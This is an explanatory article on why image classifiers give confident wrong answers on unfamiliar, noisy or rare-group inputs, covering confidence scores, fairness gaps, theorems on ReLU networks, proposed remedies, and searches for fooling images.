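# Image classifiers outside their tested inputs: confident errors, spurious features and fairness

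## Images as points, confidence scores and group error rates

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list and a score for that label. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers run labelled images through the network, adjust the numbers until it returns the right labels, then measure its accuracy on a test set, usually images held back from the same collection. The finished program also returns a label and a score for any other image of the right size.

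Some of those other images arrive by accident. Hospital staff label and file X-rays partly by hand, and one patient may have had several body parts X-rayed, so a knee X-ray can end up in the queue for lung software. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek, Willem and colleagues, 2022) tested how CheXnet, a widely used classifier of lung disease on chest X-rays, handles such images. CheXnet was given 3,860 images from each of three collections of X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts, and it labelled all of them as lung disease. This result is partly due to its design, which gives it no way to reject an image. Such errors could still harm patients. If software sorts the queue by urgency, a knee X-ray with a confident false finding might move ahead of a chest X-ray from a patient with a collapsed lung.

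Newer systems make the same kind of mistake. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Harrison.ai's radiology model, which writes free text instead of picking from a list. Testers gave the model a synthetic X-ray of a human chest with an apple inside it. The model reported a left breast prosthesis, and its confidence stayed high when the testers challenged the answer. The company points out that an apple and an implant look alike on an X-ray, which makes the error understandable. The example is also only one image, and Harrison.ai had not yet tuned the model's confidence signal to match how often its answers are right.

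### Input space and the data manifold

A greyscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high can be written as a list of 784 numbers, each a brightness from 0 to 255. Just as two numbers locate a point on a map, these 784 numbers locate a point in a space with 784 dimensions. A classifier's input space is the set of all points it can accept, one for each possible image of the right size. Two images that differ only slightly in brightness are close together in this space.

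Each of the 784 pixels can take 256 values, so this space contains 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits in this format, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A colour photograph at a common working size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so there are roughly 10^362,500 possible images of that size.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because nearly every point in input space is static that no camera produces. Natural images of a given kind are assumed to lie in a thin, lower-dimensional part of that space, called the data manifold. It is like a crumpled sheet of paper in a room. The room has three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate an ant on the paper. Similarly, turning a cow's head or dimming the light changes thousands of pixels, but each is a single kind of change.

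In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of dimensions of the sheet that images lie on from the distances between neighbouring images. On a sheet of dimension d, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^d, so the spacing of an image's nearest neighbours gives an estimate of d. They estimated 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, a collection of over a million web photographs with 150,528 values per image, and 7 to 13 for MNIST. They checked the method on artificial pictures from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates were near ten.

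These figures are uncertain. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, showed that estimators of this type give values that are too low, and that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. A check at ten dimensions cannot rule out this error for photographs, so 43 is better read as a lower bound. The images may also not lie on a single sheet. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found evidence that common image collections lie on several disconnected pieces with different dimensions.

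A more awkward weakness of the assumption is that nobody can say where the manifold of photographs ends, and better estimates would not fix this. A dimension counts directions and gives no test of whether a particular image belongs. Suppose someone adds random noise to a photograph of a cow, a little at a time, until only static remains. The first image is on the manifold and the last is off it, but no known measurement identifies the step at which the image left. The term "off-manifold" is therefore safe for extreme cases but doubtful near the boundary. Pope and colleagues also concede that one cannot be sure a dataset resembles a sample from a manifold at all.

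### What a confidence score compares

Just before it answers, a typical classifier computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If z₁ to z_K are the logits of K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

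If a classifier gives an image logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives 93.6% for cat, 4.7% for dog and 1.7% for horse. Another image with logits of −6, −9 and −10 gets the same percentages. Its exponentials are tiny, but lowering every logit by 10 multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number, which cancels.

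Softmax confidence thus measures how well a class fits relative to the other listed classes. It cannot indicate "none of these", because the percentages for the listed classes must add up to 100. With three classes, the highest score cannot fall below 33.3%. The emergency-department classifier in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) chooses between hives, shingles and cellulitis, so it would still label a photograph of contact dermatitis or a drug rash as one of the three. An even split is also hard to interpret, since it can arise when two classes fit equally well or when no class fits.

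The exponential also magnifies differences between logits. If the cat's logit in the first example rises from 4 to 7, confidence goes from 93.6% to 99.7%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST digits and tested it on other kinds of images. Its confidence averaged 91% on random static and 92% on printed letters and other typeface characters. Still, when they paired a real digit with an image of static, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. A score of 91% is therefore misleading if read as a 91% chance of being correct, but more useful when compared with the scores ordinary digits get.

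Even that comparison weakens when ordinary images are ambiguous. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) discusses a version of the digit task with added images that fall between two digits. Low confidence is correct for these images, so it becomes a less reliable sign that an image is foreign. The figure comparable to the 90% above is 84%.

The softmax formula cannot explain CheXnet's errors on the knee X-rays, because CheXnet does not use it. A patient can have several lung diseases at once, so the network passes each disease's logit separately through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 4 becomes 98.2% and a logit of −6 becomes 0.2%, whatever the other logits are, so the network could indicate "none of these" by giving every disease a value near zero. Wollek and colleagues suggest that it failed anyway because it was trained only on chest X-rays, so its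 outputs are conditional on the image showing a chest. The problem then lies partly in how the logits behave away from the training images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a common family of networks, softmax confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction if the input can move outward without limit.

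### Three senses of "unexplored"

A classifier's untested images differ in kind, and a safeguard that works for one kind may do nothing for another.

An off-manifold input, such as white noise, resembles no natural image of the kind the classifier was built for. Hein and colleagues used noise in their experiments because random pixels have little or no chance of forming a handwritten digit, so a high confidence score on noise cannot be right by luck.

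Many untested images are natural images from a different source than the training data. Researchers call any image from a different source out-of-distribution, or OOD. The term also covers noise, but most work on it concerns natural images, where *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates two situations. In the more studied one, the image shows a class that is missing from the classifier's list. The knee X-ray is one example, and *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021) reports a subtler one, in which a skin classifier trained only on melanomas and moles returned about the same confidence on two other types of skin growth as on melanomas. In the less studied situation, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a chest X-ray comes from another hospital. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) reports that when researchers tested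 two networks that detect collapsed lungs on a new collection of chest X-rays, the ranking of the two reversed. One of them raised confident false alarms, and heat maps of its most influential pixels highlighted the same patch of the upper right lung as in its correct detections.

An unseen combination is a natural image that pairs familiar elements in a way rare or absent in training. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested software on photographs of cows by the sea. For one photograph it returned "no person" with a confidence of 0.99, followed by "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", but not "cow". For another, the closest label to "cow" was "mammal", at 0.96. Pasture is probably a spurious feature here, one that accompanies the label "cow" in the training photographs but is not part of its meaning. A larger collection could not cover every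 pairing, because just twenty yes-or-no properties of a scene make 1,048,576 combinations, more than nine times the number of X-rays in the collection used for CheXnet.

Some images are hard to sort this way. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly to change the classifier's answer. A person would still call it a photograph of a cow, and it lies very close to a real one. Whether it is off the manifold depends on exactly where the manifold's edge is, which nobody can specify. Harrison.ai's apple is also hard to place. It looks like a radiograph and both of its elements are familiar to people, which suggests an unseen combination, but no X-ray machine took the image.

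The case with the most at stake is a clear portrait of someone from a group that is rare in the training data. The picture may come from the same camera and source as the rest, and if the training set included a few such people, it is not strictly out-of-distribution. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) calls such inputs atypical, and treats an image as more atypical the less probable it is under every class the network has learned. That seems the right way to handle the portrait, because the person is as natural a subject as anyone else and the rarity is a property of the training data.

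### Error rates, group gaps and calibration

Whether rarity harms such people depends on the errors the classifier makes on them, which overall accuracy can hide. The invented counts below are for a classifier that labels people as ill or healthy from an image. In each group, one person in five is ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, labelled ill | 180 | 30 |
| Ill, labelled healthy | 20 | 10 |
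| Healthy, labelled ill | 40 | 2 |
| Healthy, labelled healthy | 760 | 158 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1.25% |

The false negative rate is the share of ill people whom the classifier labels healthy, which is 20 out of 200 in group A and 10 out of 40 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it labels ill, which is 40 out of 800 in group A and 2 out of 160 in group B. A group gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates. Here the false negative rate is 15 percentage points higher in group B and the false positive rate is 3.75 points higher in group A, although accuracy is the same in both groups. A lower threshold for labelling someone ill would catch more of the ill people in group B but also produce more false positives.

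The gap in error rates between groups is also uncertain when a group is small. Group B has only 40 ill people, so the 95% confidence interval for its false negative rate runs from about 14% to 40%.

A classifier's confidence scores are well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Suppose that every "healthy" answer in the table came with 97% confidence. Across both groups, 918 of the 948 "healthy" answers are correct, which is 97%, so the score looks well calibrated. In group B, however, only 158 of 168 are correct, or 94%, so the classifier is overconfident for the group whose illness it misses more often. Similarly, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that real networks' predictions for atypical inputs were less accurate than other predictions with similar confidence.

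A well-calibrated classifier can also get individual images wrong at full confidence. On 100 photographs from a hospital that had supplied no training images, the skin classifier of Lee and colleagues gave 84 of its answers a score that rounded to 1.00, and 83 of those were right. The other was a case of shingles that it labelled as hives. All 100 patients had one of the three listed diseases, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle other rashes.

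A fairness audit usually measures gaps in error rates between groups. The auditors collect test images with known correct labels and a record of each person's group, fix the threshold, count the four outcomes for each group and compare the rates. Some audits also compare calibration or look for the causes of a gap. The results of every audit depend on the images in the test set. *CheXbreak* (2021), a related analysis of ten leading chest X-ray models, found that older patients were more likely to receive a wrong label.

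Errors cannot be counted by group if nobody recorded the group. According to *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (2026), missing information on race, ethnicity and skin tone in dermatology collections has made it hard to judge whether reported accuracy carries over from one population to another. The classifier in the study by Lee and colleagues was right on 96 of the 100 photographs, but the hospitals had not recorded skin type and all the patients were Korean, so its error rate on darker or lighter skin is unknown.

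## Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

Softmax confidence is high whenever one logit is well above the rest. Hein and colleagues' theorem explains why strange images can produce such logits in ReLU networks, which include many of the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. In later experiments, strange images often brought the logits closer together instead, so the theorem is only part of the explanation.

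### The theorem for ReLU networks

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. In a ReLU network (short for "rectified linear unit"), the unit then replaces a negative total with zero and passes on a positive one unchanged. The last layer computes the logits in the same way, except that it keeps negative totals.

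For any image, some units output zero and the others pass on their totals. While this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so every logit is a linear function of the pixels. The pattern switches where a unit's total crosses zero. For example, a network with one input x and a single unit that computes max(0, x − 2) switches at x = 2. Its output is flat below that point and rises in a straight line above it. In a network with thousands of inputs and units, the switching points divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions called polytopes, and each logit follows one linear formula within each polytope.

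Suppose we multiply every pixel value of an image by a factor α and keep increasing α. The image moves along a ray away from the origin, which is the all-black image. Polytopes are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a polytope stays inside it, so the ray cannot return to a polytope it has left. Since there are finitely many polytopes, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

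In this last polytope, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α s_k + a_k

where s_k depends on the original image x and a_k is a constant. The gap between the leading class and another class j is then

α (s_lead − s_j) + (a_lead − a_j)

The first part grows in proportion to the distance, while the second stays fixed. The confidence is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes), so it approaches 100% as the gaps grow.

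If two classes have equal constants and their logits differ by 0.5, the classifier's confidence is 62%. At ten times the distance, the logits differ by 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, although the image is no more like the winning class. With ten classes, where the top logit exceeds each of the other nine by 0.5, the same tenfold increase in distance raises confidence from 15.5% to 94.3%.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a polytope (in matrix terms, no two rows are the same). If the two leading classes did have identical weights, the gap between their scores would stay fixed and confidence could remain well below 100%. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network. Even with distinct weights, two classes can tie for the lead along particular rays, but these make up a zero share of all directions, which is why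 the theorem holds for "almost" every direction.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant, but this does not remove the effect. If the constant is 10, the image in the two-class example has to move ten times as far to reach the same confidence.

### Bounded pixel values

The main objection to the theorem is that pixel values are bounded. A pixel cannot go above 255, so the ray soon leaves input space. Hein and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the theorem does not directly apply to images. Its practical importance depends on how quickly confidence rises along the ray and whether anything similar happens among valid images.

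Researchers rescaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, generated images of random static, and multiplied each image by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers).

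Most of these scaled images contain impossible pixel values, so the researchers clipped every value above 1 to 1 and measured confidence again. With ordinary training, confidence was still above 95% on 98.7% to 99.9% of the clipped images, depending on the collection.

Limiting pixel values therefore does not prevent extreme confidence on meaningless images. But multiplying by 8.1 pushes every value above about 0.12 past the maximum, and about 88% of the values in random static are that high. A typical clipped image in the CIFAR-10 test is therefore mostly white with scattered darker or coloured specks. The result is good evidence about images like that but weaker evidence about static in general. It also does not follow from the theorem, because clipping moves the image off the ray.

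### Designs that lower confidence far away

High confidence far from the data is not a necessary property of classifiers. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compute each logit from the distances between the new image and the training images:

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here x_l is a training image, w_kl is its weight for class k and γ controls how fast its influence fades. Far from all the training images, every term is close to zero, so all the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

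The proof also specifies how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training image, and let A be the largest difference between two classes' weights, added up over all the training images. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every image more than about 2.64 from the nearest training image gets a confidence between 9% and 11%. Doubling A raises this distance only to 2.77. However, pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. Shifting a photograph of a cow sideways by a few pixels can change most of its values, so an RBF network working on raw pixels could also become uncertain about an ordinary cow. Hein and colleagues call a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

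Their own practical remedy was to change the training. In confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA, half the images in each training batch are noise, and the training penalises the network for high confidence on that half. The researchers made the noise from random values or from training images with shuffled pixels, then blurred it and stretched its contrast. In adversarial confidence enhancing training, or ACET, an algorithm also alters every noise image before each update. It changes each pixel by up to 0.3 to find a version that the network classifies with high confidence, and the network then trains on that version.

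CEDA and ACET both lowered confidence on noise with almost no loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, mean confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. However, a search near the noise images still found images on which CEDA's mean confidence was 98.5%, compared with 11.2% for ACET.

The improvement did not extend to the unfamiliar photographs that most resembled the training images. On images from CIFAR-100, mean confidence was 76.4% with ordinary training, 76.1% with CEDA and 76.4% with ACET. Noise training did help with some other natural images. On house numbers, for example, ACET lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 80.0% to 26.3%. The theorem still applied to networks trained with ACET, as the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence on static at a median factor of 45.3.

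Training a classifier to have low confidence just outside its classes does not ensure low confidence further out. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained a ReLU network to separate two clusters of points on a plane and to give low confidence on a ring of points just outside each cluster. Many points beyond the rings still got high confidence. When the researchers instead labelled the ring points as an additional "reject" class, the network also assigned the distant points to that class. This worked in two dimensions, but they could not guarantee that it would work in general.

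*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) provides a guarantee by changing how the network computes the extra class's logit. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of features, which are the outputs of the layer before the logits. The extra logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with only positive weights. Suppose there is one feature, g, and the leading ordinary logit is 3g while the extra logit is 0.1g². At g = 5 the ordinary class leads 15 to 2.5, but at g = 100 it trails 300 to 1,000. The researchers proved that confidence in the original classes cannot approach 100% along any ray, and that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually has the largest logit in almost every direction.

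One test of the method, called PreLoad, used noise with its values multiplied by 10,000. With thresholds set so that each detector accepted 95% of ordinary test images, standard networks also accepted more than 99% of the scaled noise, while PreLoad accepted none. On six more realistic collections, two of which were ordinary noise, PreLoad cut the average share of foreign images accepted by the CIFAR-10 network from 51.1% to 6.0%.

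The guarantee doesn't seem to explain both results. PreLoad also trains its extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images, and a plain extra class trained on the same images, without the squares, accepted 5.7% in the realistic test. On the scaled noise, the plain version's results varied widely between training runs. The squares therefore seem to matter for extreme inputs, and the additional training images for realistic ones.

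### Drift towards a constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, across eight datasets, networks' predictions drifted towards one constant answer as the inputs became less like the training data. This challenged the general belief that networks become erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The constant answer was usually close to the best one a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, which is the least confident prediction possible.

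The researchers measured strangeness by training a simple classifier to tell the training collection from the new one. A score of 0.5 meant it could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it always could. They then measured how far the main network's predictions were from the constant answer. The tests included corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces and skin images from patients in another country. The trend also held for product reviews and three training objectives, so it does not depend on softmax.

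The researchers traced the drift to a signal that shrinks as it passes through the layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by weights and adds biases. In a trained network, the weights respond strongly to the directions in feature space that training images usually occupy. The features of a strange image fit those directions less well, so the weighted sums come out smaller. This loss can compound: if each of five layers passed on 70% of the usual signal, only about 17% would be left. The biases are the same for every image, so as the signal shrinks, they increasingly determine the output. When the researchers removed the signal at a late layer and kept only the biases, the output closely matched the constant answer.

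Kang and colleagues also reported two exceptions. Handwritten digits altered to fool the network produced larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant answer. In a network that estimates age from faces, scattered bright and dark specks had the same effect, and faces with more specks got higher age estimates. The researchers suggest the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

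A network that drifts towards the constant answer also does not always become more cautious. If 95% of the X-rays in a training set are healthy, the constant answer is "healthy" with 95% confidence. A network that fell back on it for an unreadable scan would confidently report that the patient was healthy, with no information about them. *Exactness at Inference*, a 2026 analysis of how models behave outside their training data, describes a plausible constant as in some respects more dangerous than a visibly extreme output, because it arouses less suspicion.

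### Missing familiar features

A year before Kang and colleagues, *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposed a similar explanation for objects from unknown classes. A network learns features that respond to parts and patterns of its training classes, such as wheels or fur. An unknown object activates fewer of these features, which leaves less to raise any logit. On this view, a low top logit indicates that familiar features are missing, not that the network has detected something new. The network may have no features that respond to what is new in the object.

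Their measurements fit this account. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a known class activated about ten features above a set level, and an image from one of the other four classes activated about six. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in photographs to find out which features depended on it. Across 857 images of unknown objects, missing object features accounted for nearly all the variation in the top logit, and for about 83% of the shortfall in the image with the lowest top logit.

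The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a familiar object should make it seem unknown. In randomly chosen pairs of one known and one unknown object, the known object had the higher top logit 67% of the time. After the researchers blurred the known objects, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The hypothesis also predicts that training on more classes should help separate known objects from unknown ones. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, adding 80 classes to the ten known ones raised the equivalent figure from 76% to 89%.

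Softmax discards part of this signal because it keeps only the differences between logits. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) therefore recommends using the highest logit itself. But the advantage was small in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. On CIFAR-10, the highest logit ranked the pairs correctly 88.3% of the time, compared with 87.8% for softmax confidence.

Measuring familiarity does not help detect an unknown object that shares many features with a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap" in which classifiers tend to confidently mistake new categories for very similar known ones. The skin classifier that was about as confident on two unlisted growths as on melanomas may be an example. Dietterich and Guyer also point out that a photograph with both a known and an unknown object can get a high top logit from the known one alone.

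A classifier's confidence may not drop at all on unfamiliar inputs, as a recent result from outside image recognition shows. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) describes a network that identifies plant diseases from electronic nose readings. The network's confidence stayed near the maximum on a disease withheld from training, and it was higher for a known sample than for a withheld one only 57% of the time. A distance computed from five of the network's internal features ranked such pairs correctly 97% of the time. The study's comparisons between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the large difference suggests that the features contained information about the unfamiliar disease that the softmax score did not reflect.

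### Do the two findings conflict?

Hein and colleagues measure distance from the training data differently from Kang and colleagues. In Hein and colleagues' theorem, an image moves further away as its pixel values get larger. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a collection of images is further away if a simple classifier can more easily tell it from the training data. Static is very easy to tell from photographs, but its pixel values need not be any larger.

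Both findings can therefore be true of the same network. Suppose a strange image activates the features so weakly that the logit gap between two classes is 0.05, which gives 51% confidence. If the image is already in its last polytope and the constants are equal, multiplying its pixel values by 100 raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%. Weak features delay the rise in confidence but do not prevent it. The mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues covers only inputs of limited size, so it does not contradict a theorem about inputs of unlimited size.

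*Exactness at Inference* also treats each result as correct in its own setting, partly on the grounds that softmax outputs are bounded. This bound does little to settle the question for confidence, which is already as misleading as possible at 100%.

Among valid images the two findings do suggest different expectations, and the measurements by Hein and colleagues support both. These are the mean confidences of their ordinarily trained networks:

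| Training collection | Its own test images | A foreign collection | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | 82.1% (letters) | 46.3% |
| SVHN house numbers | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 76.4% (CIFAR-100) | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 75.1% | 56.0% (CIFAR-10) | 61.4% |

Every network was less confident on foreign images than on its own test images, as Kang and colleagues would expect. For MNIST, confidence also kept falling as the images became stranger. But the two networks trained on photographs were more confident on noise than on unfamiliar photographs, and 82.5% is far above the constant answer of 10%. The blurred noise contains soft patches of light and colour, which may activate some of the same features as real objects. The drift towards the constant answer is therefore common but too unreliable to serve as a safety mechanism.

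Confidence seems to depend on how strongly an image activates the learned features, and in which combination. Distance from the training data matters only through its effect on those features. Larger pixel values and deliberate alterations can strengthen them, while unfamiliar content often weakens them. Squaring helps when features are large, but unfamiliar natural images tend to have small ones, which would also explain why the squares in PreLoad added so little in the realistic tests.

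### Transformers and pretrained encoders

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Developers often train them on a very large general collection of images, then reuse them as encoders, which turn images into features for other tasks. The theorem does not directly apply to vision transformers because they normally include layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a layer's numbers and divides them by their spread. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 30 both become roughly −1.22, 0, 1.22, so multiplying the numbers by ten does not change the result.

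Rashid and colleagues note that the logits after such a step stay within fixed limits, which rules out the unlimited growth in the theorem. Batch normalisation, common in older image networks, gives no such protection because it uses averages from the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied idealised networks that have infinitely many units per layer and output a number instead of a class. They proved that one layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps the expected output after training bounded for every possible input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

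Bounded outputs can still be wrong. In one of their experiments, they trained networks to estimate age from photographs of people labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, then tested the networks on people labelled "Others". The best network, which had one layer normalisation, explained 68% of the variation in age among the groups it was trained on and 47% among "Others". Networks without layer normalisation did worse on "Others".

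Bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a gap of 5 between two classes is enough for 99.3%. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, proved that a classifier's confidence is low only near its decision boundaries, where two classes tie for the highest score in feature space. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, any point at least 5.07 from the nearest boundary gets at least 90% confidence. The training images' features span a distance of 10.4, while the whole feature space is 110 across. The space therefore has plenty of room for points that are far from the training data and still get high confidence, although this does not mean that real images end up there.

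The evidence on where they end up is indirect. Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking features in small image networks with and without layer normalisation, so layer normalisation does not seem to stop the drift. However, the only transformer in their main tests was a language model that classified product reviews.

*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from different layers of pretrained vision transformers. When the new images differed from the pretraining data, classifiers using final-layer features were less accurate than those using middle-layer features. A standard classifier computes its logits from the final layer, so it may be relying on the features most affected by unfamiliar images. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether confidence falls too.

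## What searches of the rest of image space have found

In the experiments so far, people chose the strange images, which were static, letters and photographs from other collections. A search algorithm can instead use the network's output to find images that get a particular score, including kinds that nobody would think to test.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that a network would classify with high confidence. The algorithm kept the highest-scoring image for each class. At each step it picked one of these images at random, altered it slightly and ran the result through the network. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that image. An altered version of the best lizard image could therefore become the best starfish image, and one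 run could cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The researchers tried two ways of representing an image. In the direct version, every pixel had its own number, and the search began from random static. In the indirect version, the algorithm evolved a small formula that computes a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. People had already used such formulas to evolve pictures that both humans and networks could recognise, so the researchers hoped for recognisable results.

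Within 200 generations, both versions of the search produced images that looked nothing like digits but that a network with an error rate below 1% on MNIST classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. On ImageNet, the direct version reached a median confidence of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although it found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The indirect version reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs.

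Many of the indirect images contained some features of their class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The algorithm only had to produce features that separate a class from the other 999, so it did not have to draw the whole object. Many images also repeated one element. When the researchers erased some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that the network added up local evidence and gave little weight to how the parts fitted together.

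Retraining helped for ImageNet but not for MNIST. The researchers added the fooling images to the training set as an extra class, trained a new network and ran the search again. For MNIST, the median confidence was still 99.15% after 15 rounds. For ImageNet, a single round cut it from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained ImageNet network also put 45 of 70 recognisable formula-drawn pictures into the "fooling" class. It had learned to spot the style of the images, so retraining may offer little protection against a search that uses another style.

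Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier only learns boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part its training images occupy. They found unrecognisable pictures in these regions, which shows that such pictures exist. But because they found them by optimising for high confidence, their results can't be used to estimate how common such pictures are.

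### Counting the images at each logit

Drawing random images and recording their logits would not be enough to estimate this. Practically every draw is static with much the same logit, so the rarer outputs would never appear.

Physicists have a similar problem. They often want to know a system's density of states, which is the number of arrangements of its parts at each energy, and random arrangements nearly all have similar energies. The Wang-Landau algorithm, published in 2001, deals with this by steering towards energies it has rarely visited. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, applied the same method to classifiers, with an image in place of the arrangement and its logit in place of the energy. Their sampler works as follows:

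1. It divides the range of logits into bins one unit wide. Each bin has a visit counter and a value S, the running estimate of the logarithm of the number of images in the bin. All of these start at zero.
2. Starting from a test image, it proposes a change to a pixel. It uses the network's gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the logit, to favour changes that lead to bins with a low S.
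3. It accepts the change with probability min(1, e^(S_old − S_new) × q). The factor q corrects for the fact that the gradient makes some changes more likely than their reverse.
4. It adds a fixed amount to the S of its current bin and one to that bin's counter.
5. When the visits are roughly even across the bins, it halves the fixed amount, resets the counters and repeats the process, keeping the S values.

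If q is 1, the sampler always accepts a move from a bin with S = 5 to one with S = 2, but it accepts the reverse move only about 5% of the time. Every visit raises the S of the current bin, so crowded bins become harder to enter. Suppose one bin contains 1,000 images and another contains 10. To visit both equally often, the sampler must be 100 times less likely to be at any given image in the first bin, so that bin's S must be higher by ln 100, or about 4.6. Once visits are even, the differences in S give the relative sizes of the bins.

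The researchers checked the sampler on a toy problem small enough to count in full. They shrank handwritten 0s and 1s to 5 by 5 pixels, each black or white, which allows 2^25 images, or about 34 million. They ran every one through a small network, and the sampler's estimates matched the true counts almost exactly.

Using the gradient let the search cover a much wider range of logits on full-sized digits. The original algorithm, which changes pixels at random, took 60 million steps over about ten days and explored only logits from −55 to −53. The gradient version covered −55 to 18 within two rounds.

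### A digit classifier with 97.8% accuracy

The main test used a small convolutional network (one that scans images with small filters) trained to tell 0s from 1s in 28 by 28 pixel images. The network outputs a single logit, positive for 1 and negative for 0, and it classified 97.8% of test digits correctly.

Most possible images had a logit near −55. The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of about 10^−24 that the image is a 1, so the network labels static as a 0 with near-certainty. If its output had drifted towards the constant answer, as Kang and colleagues found in other networks, the probability would have been about 50%.

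Real test digits had logits between −20 and 12. Images with these logits are extremely rare compared with static, but unrecognisable images still seemed to outnumber digits among them. The researchers drew 200 images from each five-logit range, with 50,000 pixel changes between draws to keep them independent. They found no recognisable digit among the hundreds they inspected. If 200 independent draws include no digits, digits probably make up less than 1.5% of the images in that range, and possibly far less.

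As the logit rose, more of the sampled images had a black background. A handwritten 1 usually has less ink than a 0, so a rule based on darkness would work on many real digits. Such a rule would also explain why static, which is bright on average, gets such a low logit. Liu and colleagues treat this explanation as a conjecture that needs more rigorous experiments.

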